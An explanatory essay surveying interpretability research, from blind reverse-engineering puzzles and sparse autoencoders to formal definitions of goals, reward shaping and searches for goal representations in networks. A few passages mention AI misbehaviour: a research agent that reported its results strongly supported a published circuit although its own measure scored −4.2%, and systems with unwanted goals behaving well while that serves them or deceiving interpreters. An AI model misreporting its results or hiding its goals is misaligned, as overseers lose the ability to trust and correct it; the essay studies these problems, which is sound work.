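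Casper takes the second result as a warning that networks may often interpolate between examples instead of learning a neat program, in which case the waves in the adding network are a poor guide to what other networks contain. The result also shows that knowing the task too well can lead a researcher to the wrong concept. Someone who had seen Casper's program might have searched the weights for *x*^1.5, which was probably not there. The solvers succeeded using thresholds, lookup tables and a logical AND, which any programmer knows.

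Each solution took two fairly experienced researchers about 24 working hours, and several other people who contacted Casper got stuck. Two puzzles and one successful team are too few to show how often blind searches succeed. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers similar monthly exercises, but it states the task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. Researchers have also run blind tests in which participants try to find a model's undisclosed objective.

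### A feature that nobody predicted, and its relative in mice

The high-low frequency detectors that puzzled Olah's group are a different sort of blind test, because nobody had hidden a mechanism for researchers to find. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that they found fifteen of these neurons in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 while cataloguing its early layers. Curve detectors had been less surprising because biologists had already found them in animals.

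The researchers began with the methods that had worked for curve detectors. Some of the images that activated the neurons most strongly had no object boundary where the texture changed. Many of the photographs, though, showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as a hummingbird's head, so "boundary detector" would have been a natural name. The researchers then made artificial images with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other, and varied the angle and the difference in fineness. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

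To learn how the neurons work, the researchers applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the incoming weights. This method is related to singular value decomposition, but it builds a table only by adding parts, never by subtracting them. It found two groups of earlier neurons, one that responded to fine texture at any angle and one that responded to coarse texture. All the detectors used the same two groups and differed only in where they placed each group. The similar detectors in three other networks are all about 30% of the way through the layers.

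The researchers did not specify frequency in the factorisation that separated the two groups, but they needed the concept to design the striped images, a kind of test they had borrowed from neuroscience.

Neuroscientists later found something similar in living brains, although they do not describe their work as a search for these detectors. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, point out that earlier studies of what a neuron ignores had used simple patterns such as stripes or familiar categories such as faces. Researchers had chosen these images based on strong assumptions about what they would find, so their prior concepts had limited the experiments as well as the interpretation of the results.

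Ding and colleagues tried to relax those assumptions. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response. They used this model to generate 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while producing at least 85% of the neuron's strongest predicted response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. On average, the neurons responded to these images at 75% of the level produced by their best single image, which was fairly close to the prediction.

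For many neurons, the images had a fixed pattern in one part of the neuron's field of view and a patch of a particular texture in the other. Any patch of that texture worked. In about three-quarters of the neurons, the texture was finer than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues tested this description by generating new images from it. These produced 86% of the response to the original set, whereas images made only of shifting texture produced 31%. They note that this arrangement closely resembles the high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share a way of finding boundaries.

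This is good evidence that a search can reveal a kind of structure that researchers had not built into it. The method still depended on the idea that a neuron might respond equally to very different images, and it found this structure by looking for such images. Ding and colleagues had checked the method on simulated neurons of two types that neuroscientists already understood.

### Components that arrive without names

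A sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of components, so it seems to offer a blind search at a much larger scale. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is what the tool is good for. They review two large evaluations in which it did badly. The first tested classifiers on 113 tasks that required recognising known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoder's components did no better than ones that used the model's own activations. In the second, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching component.

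In all these tasks the researcher names the concept at the start. Peng and colleagues contrast them with tasks where the researcher is trying to find the concept. In one project, researchers studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on representations of the headlines, picked out the components that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an autoencoder did, and people rated them more helpful.

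But Peng and colleagues use "unknown" only to mean that the researcher could not have said in advance which concept answers the question. They note that the concept itself may be familiar. Their example is a researcher who knows what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. The labels they reproduce from speeches in Congress include familiar concepts such as criticism of inaction and people called Katie or Kathryn. Results like these count against the claim that a researcher must guess the right concept beforehand, but they provide little evidence about concepts that no one has.

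The naming step makes such concepts hard to find. Typically, a language model compares texts that strongly activate a component with texts that do not, and suggests what the first group has in common. *Discover-then-Name*, a 2024 method for image models, instead matches components to a large existing vocabulary. Some word is always the closest match, so a component can get a name even if no word describes it well.

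Researchers can check a component's label by having a language model mark which new texts fit it, then comparing those marks with the component's activity. Suppose the label "legal documents" fits all 100 texts that activate a component, but also fits 150 that don't. The label is too broad, and "clauses that limit liability" might do better. If every label they try scores badly, the component may mix several concepts, be an accident of training, or track one thing for which people have no word, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

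More effort on labelling can help show whether a component is hard to label because people lack the concept or because earlier labels were poor. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes competing explanations of a component and writes prompts to test them against each other. Its labels were better than those written in a single attempt. So some components that seem to resist labelling have only had a bad label, and researchers cannot yet infer much about missing human concepts from the components that are still unlabelled.

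### Chess ideas taught by example

Chess makes it easier to look for concepts that people lack, because the best programs play much better than any person and players have a rich vocabulary to compare them with. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, searched a transformer that plays at grandmaster level for six ideas from chess manuals, including control of the centre. For each idea they looked for a direction *v* in the activations such that

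$$v\cdot r_{\text{with}} > v\cdot r_{\text{without}}$$

where *r* is the network's activations for a position with or without the idea. In the early layers, this identified the ideas with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, the figure had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%.

Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift from human concepts towards alien ones. That is possible, but a failed probe shows only that the probe could not detect the concept. The later layers might store it in a more complicated form, or discard it once the network has used it to choose a move. Searching for familiar concepts can show where probes stop detecting them, but it cannot describe what replaces them.

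Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, presents a method for uncovering the remainder, which Schut and colleagues applied to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero considers several possible continuations of a game. The researchers compared those it preferred with those it rejected, and did not have to specify what the preferred ones had in common, because they searched for sparse directions along which AlphaZero's activations were consistently larger for the preferred continuations.

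Most such directions would be useless, so the researchers kept only those that passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose more of the stronger version's moves after learning the direction from example positions. Second, to test whether the direction was new to people, the researchers required it to be easier to express using activations from AlphaZero's own games than using activations from human games.

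Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and solved a fresh set. The researchers gave them no explanation in words. All four did better on the fresh set than on the first, though some improved far more than others. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles could account for part of the gain.

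In this experiment, a program isolated a pattern, another program showed that it could be learned, and people began to use it before anyone had defined it. This reverses the order that the strong claim about prior concepts requires. But the researchers could tell whether the grandmasters had learned something useful because AlphaZero was the stronger player, so they could check the grandmasters' moves against its moves. That check does not show whether a person's description of the concept is right.

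### A fractal that theory predicted

Shai, Marzen and colleagues had the theory before they made the observation reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They drew on computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer must keep track of to predict a process.

Suppose a hidden machine has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 90% or moves to each of the other states with probability 5%. It then prints a letter, which matches its new state 85% of the time and is each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who sees only the letters cannot be sure of the state, but can calculate how probable each one is. If *b* is the list of current probabilities and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of chances of moving from one state to another and printing the letter *x*, the new list is

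$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } b\,T^{(x)}}$$

| Letters seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

The three probabilities add up to 100%, so each row is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. Each new letter moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle. Because there are three letters, the possible points form a fractal made of three distorted copies of the whole pattern, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

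Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter produced by a machine of this kind. They calculated the correct probabilities after each sequence. Then they used linear regression, a standard way of fitting one set of numbers to another, to find the flat slice of the activations that best matched those probabilities. The slice contained the fractal, which was absent before training and sharpened as training went on. In a second process, some sequences give the same odds for the next letter but different odds for letters further ahead. The network represented these sequences differently, as the theory predicts.

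The regression fits the activations to a target that someone has already calculated, so the researchers could not have made the discovery this way without the theory. Someone else might still have found the pattern by chance. If the slice accounted for much of the variation in the activations, principal component analysis could have revealed a triangular fractal, which few people would overlook. An observer could then have coloured the points by the last letter and seen three copies of the pattern, then coloured them by the last two letters and seen nine. This would have been enough to show that a point's position depends on the recent letters in a nested way, but recognising the position as a set of probabilities would have taken some knowledge of how evidence changes beliefs.

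It is unclear whether anyone would have done this, since a researcher has little reason to make the plot without expecting to see something in it. The researchers used the theory to decide which plot to make, and its prediction was so specific that a match was unlikely to be luck. This is the best example so far of a formal theory that described a network's contents before anyone looked. But the researchers could calculate the predicted picture only because they had built the hidden machine. Nobody knows the hidden machine that generates ordinary English, so for a language model researchers can use the theory to work out what sort of thing to expect, but they can't calculate a specific picture to check against the network.

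### AI agents as observers

A person may fail to recognise a discrete logarithm or a coset because they have never studied number theory or group theory. A language model's training data covers both, along with most other published mathematics. If recognising a mechanism depends on familiarity with the right concepts, AI agents that run interpretability experiments should have a large advantage over people.

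Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 small transformers. Each had been trained to follow the steps of a known program, for tasks such as counting and sorting, so the researchers knew what its parts did. They chose these networks partly because a language model agent might remember the published explanation of a famous network. The agent received a few examples of inputs and outputs and a list of the relevant parts. For each part, it made observations, proposed a role and tested the proposal by intervening.

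| Model behind the agent | Chose the right type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Identified the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

There were five types of role, and 72 of the 163 parts had the most common type, so an agent that always chose it would have scored 44%. Khan and colleagues showed the agent the list of types only after it had settled on its explanations, so that the list would not limit its thinking. They found that the stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses. Most failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that did not run or left a hypothesis unresolved. Finding a suitable concept was therefore not the main difficulty in these experiments, but the concepts were ones like "count how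 often this letter has appeared", which a person could also have thought of easily.

An agent's training data can also mislead people about what it has discovered. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of circuits from six published analyses and compared its explanations with the human ones. The agent did fairly well, but the model showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. A model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step also did about as well as the agent, which designed its own experiments.

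In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a research agent tried to replicate a well-known circuit in a language model. It reported that its results strongly supported the published account, although the circuit scored −4.2% on the agent's own measure of performance. The evaluators suspect that the agent was repeating work from its training data. If so, it had the right concepts but applied them without checking them against its results, as a person with a favourite theory might.

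Agents sometimes noticed what people had missed, however. Researchers had labelled one attention head a previous-token head, but Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently see it behave like one. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. They also propose a way to grade explanations without a human answer to compare them with. If an agent claims that two parts do the same job, exchanging them should leave the network's behaviour largely unchanged. This test can reveal a false grouping even if nobody has a name for what the parts do.

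People have made faster progress with agents that reverse engineer ordinary software. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), three AI agents understood two programs about as well as the best human experts and finished roughly four to seven times faster. But programmers wrote that software, so its parts embodied ideas that programmers share, which may not be true of the parts of a trained network.

An AI agent that knows most published mathematics could try the transform for addition, then the one for multiplication, then every subgroup of a group, so not knowing the right one would rarely stop it. This would probably have prevented the mistaken conclusion that multiplication uses every frequency. But the people who made that mistake could have found the discrete logarithm in a textbook, so an agent also needs a reason to try it, or enough computing time to try everything. And nobody had published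 approximate cosets or ρ-sets before researchers studied the networks they needed them to explain. An agent may well be able to invent such concepts, but a benchmark of counting and sorting cannot show whether it does. A more informative test would use networks whose best explanation needs mathematics that was published after the agent was trained or does not yet exist.

People would then have to understand what the agent had found. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose having language models teach people such concepts in conversation, by working out what a person already knows and choosing examples slightly beyond it (*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*). A successor to AlphaZero might teach a grandmaster this way, by setting puzzles and answering questions instead of presenting a fixed set of moves. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method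 relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in one that is trying to deceive. Someone who wants to know a model's goals cannot assume that it will cooperate, so they would need some way to check what it teaches against the network itself.

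## Why a goal may be harder to recognise than an algorithm

Economists and computer scientists have had formal concepts of a goal for decades. Abel and Ho (2026) list eleven in *The syntax and semantics of goals* and describe the list as incomplete. The argument for having the concept first relies on the premise that nobody has such a concept, which is false if taken literally. However, nobody knows which of these concepts, if any, describes something inside a trained network. Researchers also have much less to check a guess against than they had with addition.

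### A network whose task nobody knows

Nanda and colleagues knew that their network did addition, so they could check a proposed mechanism against the right answer to every sum. In Marr's terms, they knew the computational level and were looking for the algorithm. Someone looking for a goal doesn't yet know the computational level, because they are looking for what the system is trying to do.

The solvers of Casper's puzzles could ask Casper whether they had found the right rule, but if a system picks up an unintended goal during training, there is nobody to ask. Success and failure are also harder to interpret when a system is pursuing a goal than when it is doing sums. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system may fail to achieve a goal because it lacks the ability, and that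 a system with an unwanted goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ran into the same problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest, and sorting them requires claims about what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues argue that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. An observer can reasonably guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and so can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the desires and the beliefs, and the beliefs change easily with the prompt.

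### What each definition would have a researcher look for

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as either a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. These would look different inside a network. A target would be a goal representation, an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the system's choices towards it. With a ranking, no single outcome may stand out, so a researcher would have to find where the network compares outcomes.

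Economists write a ranking as a utility function, which assigns a number *U*(*x*) to each outcome *x*. An agent with this utility function chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,U(x)$$

A researcher would therefore look for a number that depends on the outcome but not on the action that leads to it, and that affects which action the network chooses. Abel and Ho explain that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so a single utility of 4.3 is uninformative until the researcher compares it with the utilities of other outcomes.

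In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the usual notion is a reward function. It assigns a number to each step, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The value function gives the total that an agent can expect to collect from a state *s* onwards:

$$V(s)=E\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots\right]$$

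Here *R*₁ is the reward for the next step, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1.

An agent moves along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. It can step left or right, but a step left from A leaves it at A. Entering C earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. If the agent always steps right and the discount is 0.9, the value of B is 1 and the value of A is 0.9. The value of C is 0 because no rewards remain.

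A researcher trying to find this reward function in a network would look for a signal that appears only on the step into C. The network may not contain such a signal, because the training program supplies the reward from outside and a trained network can keep stepping right without calculating it. The network is more likely to contain an estimate of the value function, which helps with choosing moves. But that estimate is a poor guide to the goal, because it is highest at B, the square before the one the agent is heading for.

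A reward function may also be unable to express an agent's goal. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right button, and its goal is to press the same button in both. If each reward depends only on the current room and button, the total rewards for left-left and right-right add up to the same amount as those for left-right and right-left, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable plans therefore cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho cite a general theorem that some sets of acceptable behaviour have no reward function of this kind. Someone who searched such an agent for rewards attached to single steps would find nothing that matched its goal, even though the goal can be stated in one short sentence.

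*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines goal-directedness without using any internal quantity. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which an observer may treat a system as having beliefs and desires if this helps to predict its behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict its decisions by assuming it maximises that function.

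Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Let reaching the cheese have a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The model of an imperfect cheese-seeker gives each direction *d* the probability

$$P(d)=\frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{e^{\beta U(\text{left})}+e^{\beta U(\text{right})}}$$

where β sets how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives 80%. The score is the average log-probability that this model assigns to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin flip:

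$$(0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2)-\log\tfrac12\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

This definition is exact, but the researcher still has to guess what the goal might be about. MacDermott and colleagues note that a system may score misleadingly low if it is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure. Conversely, any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score if the proposed goal is about its own actions, so applying the measure to a language model's text would reveal little. They suggest that reverse engineering a network might show which variables its goal concerns, though in 2024 they thought studying behaviour was more practical. Researchers may therefore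 need interpretability before they can apply a formal definition of a goal to a network.

### One goal, many reward functions

Suppose a network does compute a reward for each step. A researcher who found the numbers still could not simply read the goal off them, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function leave the best behaviour alone. One can choose any number Φ(*s*), called a potential, for each state, and then add the following amount to the reward for a step from *s* to *s*′:

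$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose square B in the corridor has a potential of 2 and the other squares have a potential of 0. Entering B from A now earns 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and entering C from B earns 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The best behaviour is still to walk to C, although anyone who saw these rewards would probably conclude that the agent seeks B and avoids C. At B, the only alternative is to step back to A, which earns −2. Even if the agent then acts optimally from A, the total is −2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −1.19, which is worse than −1.

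The potentials cancel along the way. Whatever the agent gains on entering a square, it loses again on leaving, with the matching discount. The total therefore changes only by the potential of the square where the agent starts, which it cannot affect. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out the proof and derives a simple rule for the new values:

$$V'(s)=V(s)-\Phi(s)$$

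The value at B falls from 1 to −1, while the value at A stays at 0.9. Klassen also points out that if the potential equals the original value function, the new values are 0 everywhere. The last column of this table shows the corridor's rewards in that case.

| Step | Original reward | With a potential of 2 at B | With potentials equal to the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 | 0 |
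| B back to A | 0 | −2 | −0.19 |
| Staying at A | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |

The last column no longer includes a reward for reaching C. The agent receives nothing for a right move and a small penalty for a wrong one, but its best behaviour is the same as before.

Other bonuses can change the goal. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Similarly, if the corridor gave a reward of 1.8 for entering B and no penalty for leaving, the best plan would be to move back and forth between A and B forever. Ng and colleagues proved that differences of potentials are the only bonuses guaranteed not to change the goal, however the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where certain kinds of facts about the environment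 are known.

Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence, and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. On this view, the three columns express the same goal in different forms, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. The corridor agent's goal is definite, but someone who inspects the rewards one at a time may not see it. The wave of frequency 3 was similarly hard to see when its eight values were written in the ordinary basis.

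One remedy is to look at quantities that potentials do not change. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that an action's advantage, meaning how it compares with the best action available, is one such quantity. In all three columns, stepping back from B is 0.19 worse than going on. But the advantages only describe how good each move is and do not single out C.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) instead search through the equivalent reward functions for one that is easy to read, such as a sparse one. In a grid of 100 squares, they disguised a reward of 1 at a single goal square with several different potentials, and their program recovered something close to the original each time. This is encouraging, but the result depends on how one measures simplicity. In the corridor, the original is the only equivalent reward function with only one non-zero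 entry. Jenner and Gleave could not minimise such a count by gradual adjustment, so one of their methods minimised the average size of the rewards. In the corridor, that measure would hide the goal by favouring the last column, whose entries have a total size of 0.28, compared with 1 for the original.

Jenner and Gleave also tried reward functions that other programs had learned from examples or from comparisons. In the grid, these remained hard to read even after the search, apparently because they were not equivalent to the true reward. Calling two reward functions equivalent also assumes that the agent finds the best behaviour. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to leave A under the original reward, but would walk straight to C under either of the others.

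### Behaviour that fits every goal

A goal is even harder to infer from behaviour if the agent may be bad at pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. An agent that walks from A to C might want to reach C and plan well, want to avoid C and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and walk there out of habit.

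Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces the opposite explanation, which is hardly any longer. The explanation from habit needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is probably simpler than the sensible one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well.

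Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. By that standard, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a further principle, such as whether describing the system as having a goal helps to explain it. Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary.

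These results mostly concern an observer who sees only behaviour, so they are partly an argument for looking inside the network. A network that plans its way to C compares the results of possible moves, while one that acts from habit maps each square directly to a move. Researchers might be able to tell these apart from the weights even if they behave identically. They might not be able to distinguish a planner that aims for C and picks the best moves from one that aims to avoid C and picks the worst, because picking the highest of several numbers is the same as picking the lowest of their negatives. Both descriptions predict that the network will go to C, so someone who only wants to know what it will do can use either.

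### Whether there is a goal inside to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask what it means for a mouse to have the goal of eating cheese. Would any cheese do, and would the mouse still go for cheese it could only eat later? A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. Each added detail makes a slightly different goal, and the same behaviour may fit many of them.

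The concept of a goal is imprecise, but so are other concepts that researchers have used successfully. For example, Elhage and colleagues discovered attention heads that copy, although they never found a fully satisfactory definition of copying.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise two more specific objections to looking inside a system for its goal. Two systems, or two parts of one system, may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that always finds the cheese might only be searching for something yellow. In that case, finding the mouse's yellow detector would still be useful, because a researcher could then predict that the mouse would also run towards a lemon.

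To support their position, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and from this the two conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because the probes may have failed only for want of the right description of the networks, much as the ordinary Fourier transform failed on the multiplying network. A linear network with several layers computes the same function as a single matrix, the product of its layers, and that matrix should reveal which task the network performs. Many different sets of layers have the same product, so the task can be hard to identify from the raw weights.

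Their evidence from biology is harder to answer. They cite recordings from mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, and infer that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If trained networks work this way, a researcher could search for a representation of the goal and find nothing, even in a system that reliably reaches it.

A researcher could try to isolate a goal by training a network to pursue one reward, retraining it to pursue another in the same environment, and treating the difference between the two sets of weights as the change of goal. This assumes that the network stores its goal separately and works out its moves afresh each time. If it has learned the moves directly, retraining changes those as well, and the difference includes both the new goal and the new moves. A researcher who couldn't interpret the result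 would at least have learned that their concept of a goal was too simple.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. They would prefer to watch AI systems interact in realistic simulations, without trying to say what goals the systems have. But a system with an unwanted goal might behave well in a simulation because doing so serves that goal, which is one reason to look inside the system as well.

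### Recognising goals without a theory

People recognise goals all the time without a formal definition. Anyone who watches a cat creep up on a bird can see that the cat wants to catch it. Smith and colleagues say that people also easily attribute beliefs and goals to language models, and that doing so often helps them get what they want from the model. If a rough notion of a goal works so well for interpreting behaviour, it might be enough to begin searching for goals inside a network.

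Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to be careful with this evidence. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, although behaviour alone cannot establish what that person wants, so they must share assumptions about what people are like. These assumptions work well for humans and fairly well for animals, which have familiar needs such as eating and escaping danger. Nobody knows how well they fit a system without those needs.

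A stronger defence of the rough notion is that experiments can refine it. Suppose a rat has learned to run through a maze to find water. It might be pursuing the water or repeating a habit. Psychologists can test this by moving the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little training, Abel and Ho count this as evidence that it has a goal. The test requires only the idea that a goal-directed animal changes its behaviour when the outcome changes, not a utility function. Dufay similarly varied the material until he could distinguish the two electricities.

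Some researchers now treat language models similarly. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) turns the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention into conditions that an experiment can check. The internal state must form before the action begins, allow more than one way of carrying it out, and last while the action is under way. Arghal and colleagues also search a network for information about its goal without assuming any particular reward function.

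To refine a notion like this, researchers need cases in which someone already knows the goal. The psychologists put the water in the maze, and Sen Sharma and colleagues wrote the tasks into the prompts. A test that works in these cases might still miss a goal that nobody supplied, and researchers would have no known answer to check the result against.

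## What searches for goals inside networks have found

Researchers who search a network for a goal usually start with a rough notion of what a goal is and refine it as they go. Neuroscientists studied reward in a similar way, and one of their best-known successes depended on an idea from another field.

### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

Some brain cells signal to others by releasing dopamine. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of these cells in monkeys. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light always came on shortly before the juice, the cells fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the light came on but no juice followed, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

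Cells that simply signalled reward would have gone on firing at the juice. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

The error is the difference between the value the animal expected in state *s*, *V*(*s*), and what it got, the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the next state *s*′. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the discount γ is 1, and the monkey has no warning that the light is about to come on.

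| | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 1 | −1 |

These are the burst at the juice, its move to the light, and the drop.

Neuroscientists had noticed the pattern before they could explain it, and Richard Sutton had published the formula in 1988 as a machine learning method. Researchers therefore needed the right concept to recognise the mechanism, but not to start making the recordings. The case also suggests that a researcher who has found the signal can learn what an animal values without starting from a theory of it, by testing many events to see which ones trigger the signal.

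### A similar signal in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) already had the formula for the same error when they looked for it in Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text. They described a small game in a prompt and told Llama to collect as much reward as it could. The player chooses left or right, which leads to one of two places, and then chooses again to receive a reward. Over 30 rounds, Llama often learned the best pair of choices, while a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

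They then fitted a standard reinforcement-learning program to Llama's choices and calculated the error this program would have made at each step. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 blocks of layers and searched the unlabelled features for one that rose and fell with the error. The best match had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. When they set that feature to zero, Llama played significantly worse and its choices looked less like the program's. Turning off the least correlated feature in the same block did not make Llama's choices less like the program's.

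In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of an agent crossing a grid. The researchers found features with correlations of at least 0.75, and turning off four of them made Llama's predictions clearly less accurate.

The researchers used the formula to pick out the feature from the candidates the autoencoders produced. Without the formula, the feature would not have stood out from the many others, although someone might have noticed that its activation jumped at surprises. But the researchers had told Llama what to maximise. They found part of a mechanism for learning to get a given reward, and did not use it to discover what a system values when nobody has told it what to pursue, as one might use the dopamine signal.

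### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), the first team to report a goal representation inside a trained game-playing network, used an everyday notion of a goal, the place the network heads for. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, they studied a network that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

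Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the network's behaviour. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, they used three distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the network's position to the cheese improved the predictions even after they accounted for the length of the actual path, so the network seems to respond to cheese that is close in a straight line, even when the path to it is long.

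The researchers then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each of which is a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They plotted the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and could see, without needing a definition of a goal, that 11 of them lit up where the cheese was.

To test these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%, which suggests that the channels carry some other information too. The researchers also raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a spot of their choice, and the network often went there instead of to the real cheese.

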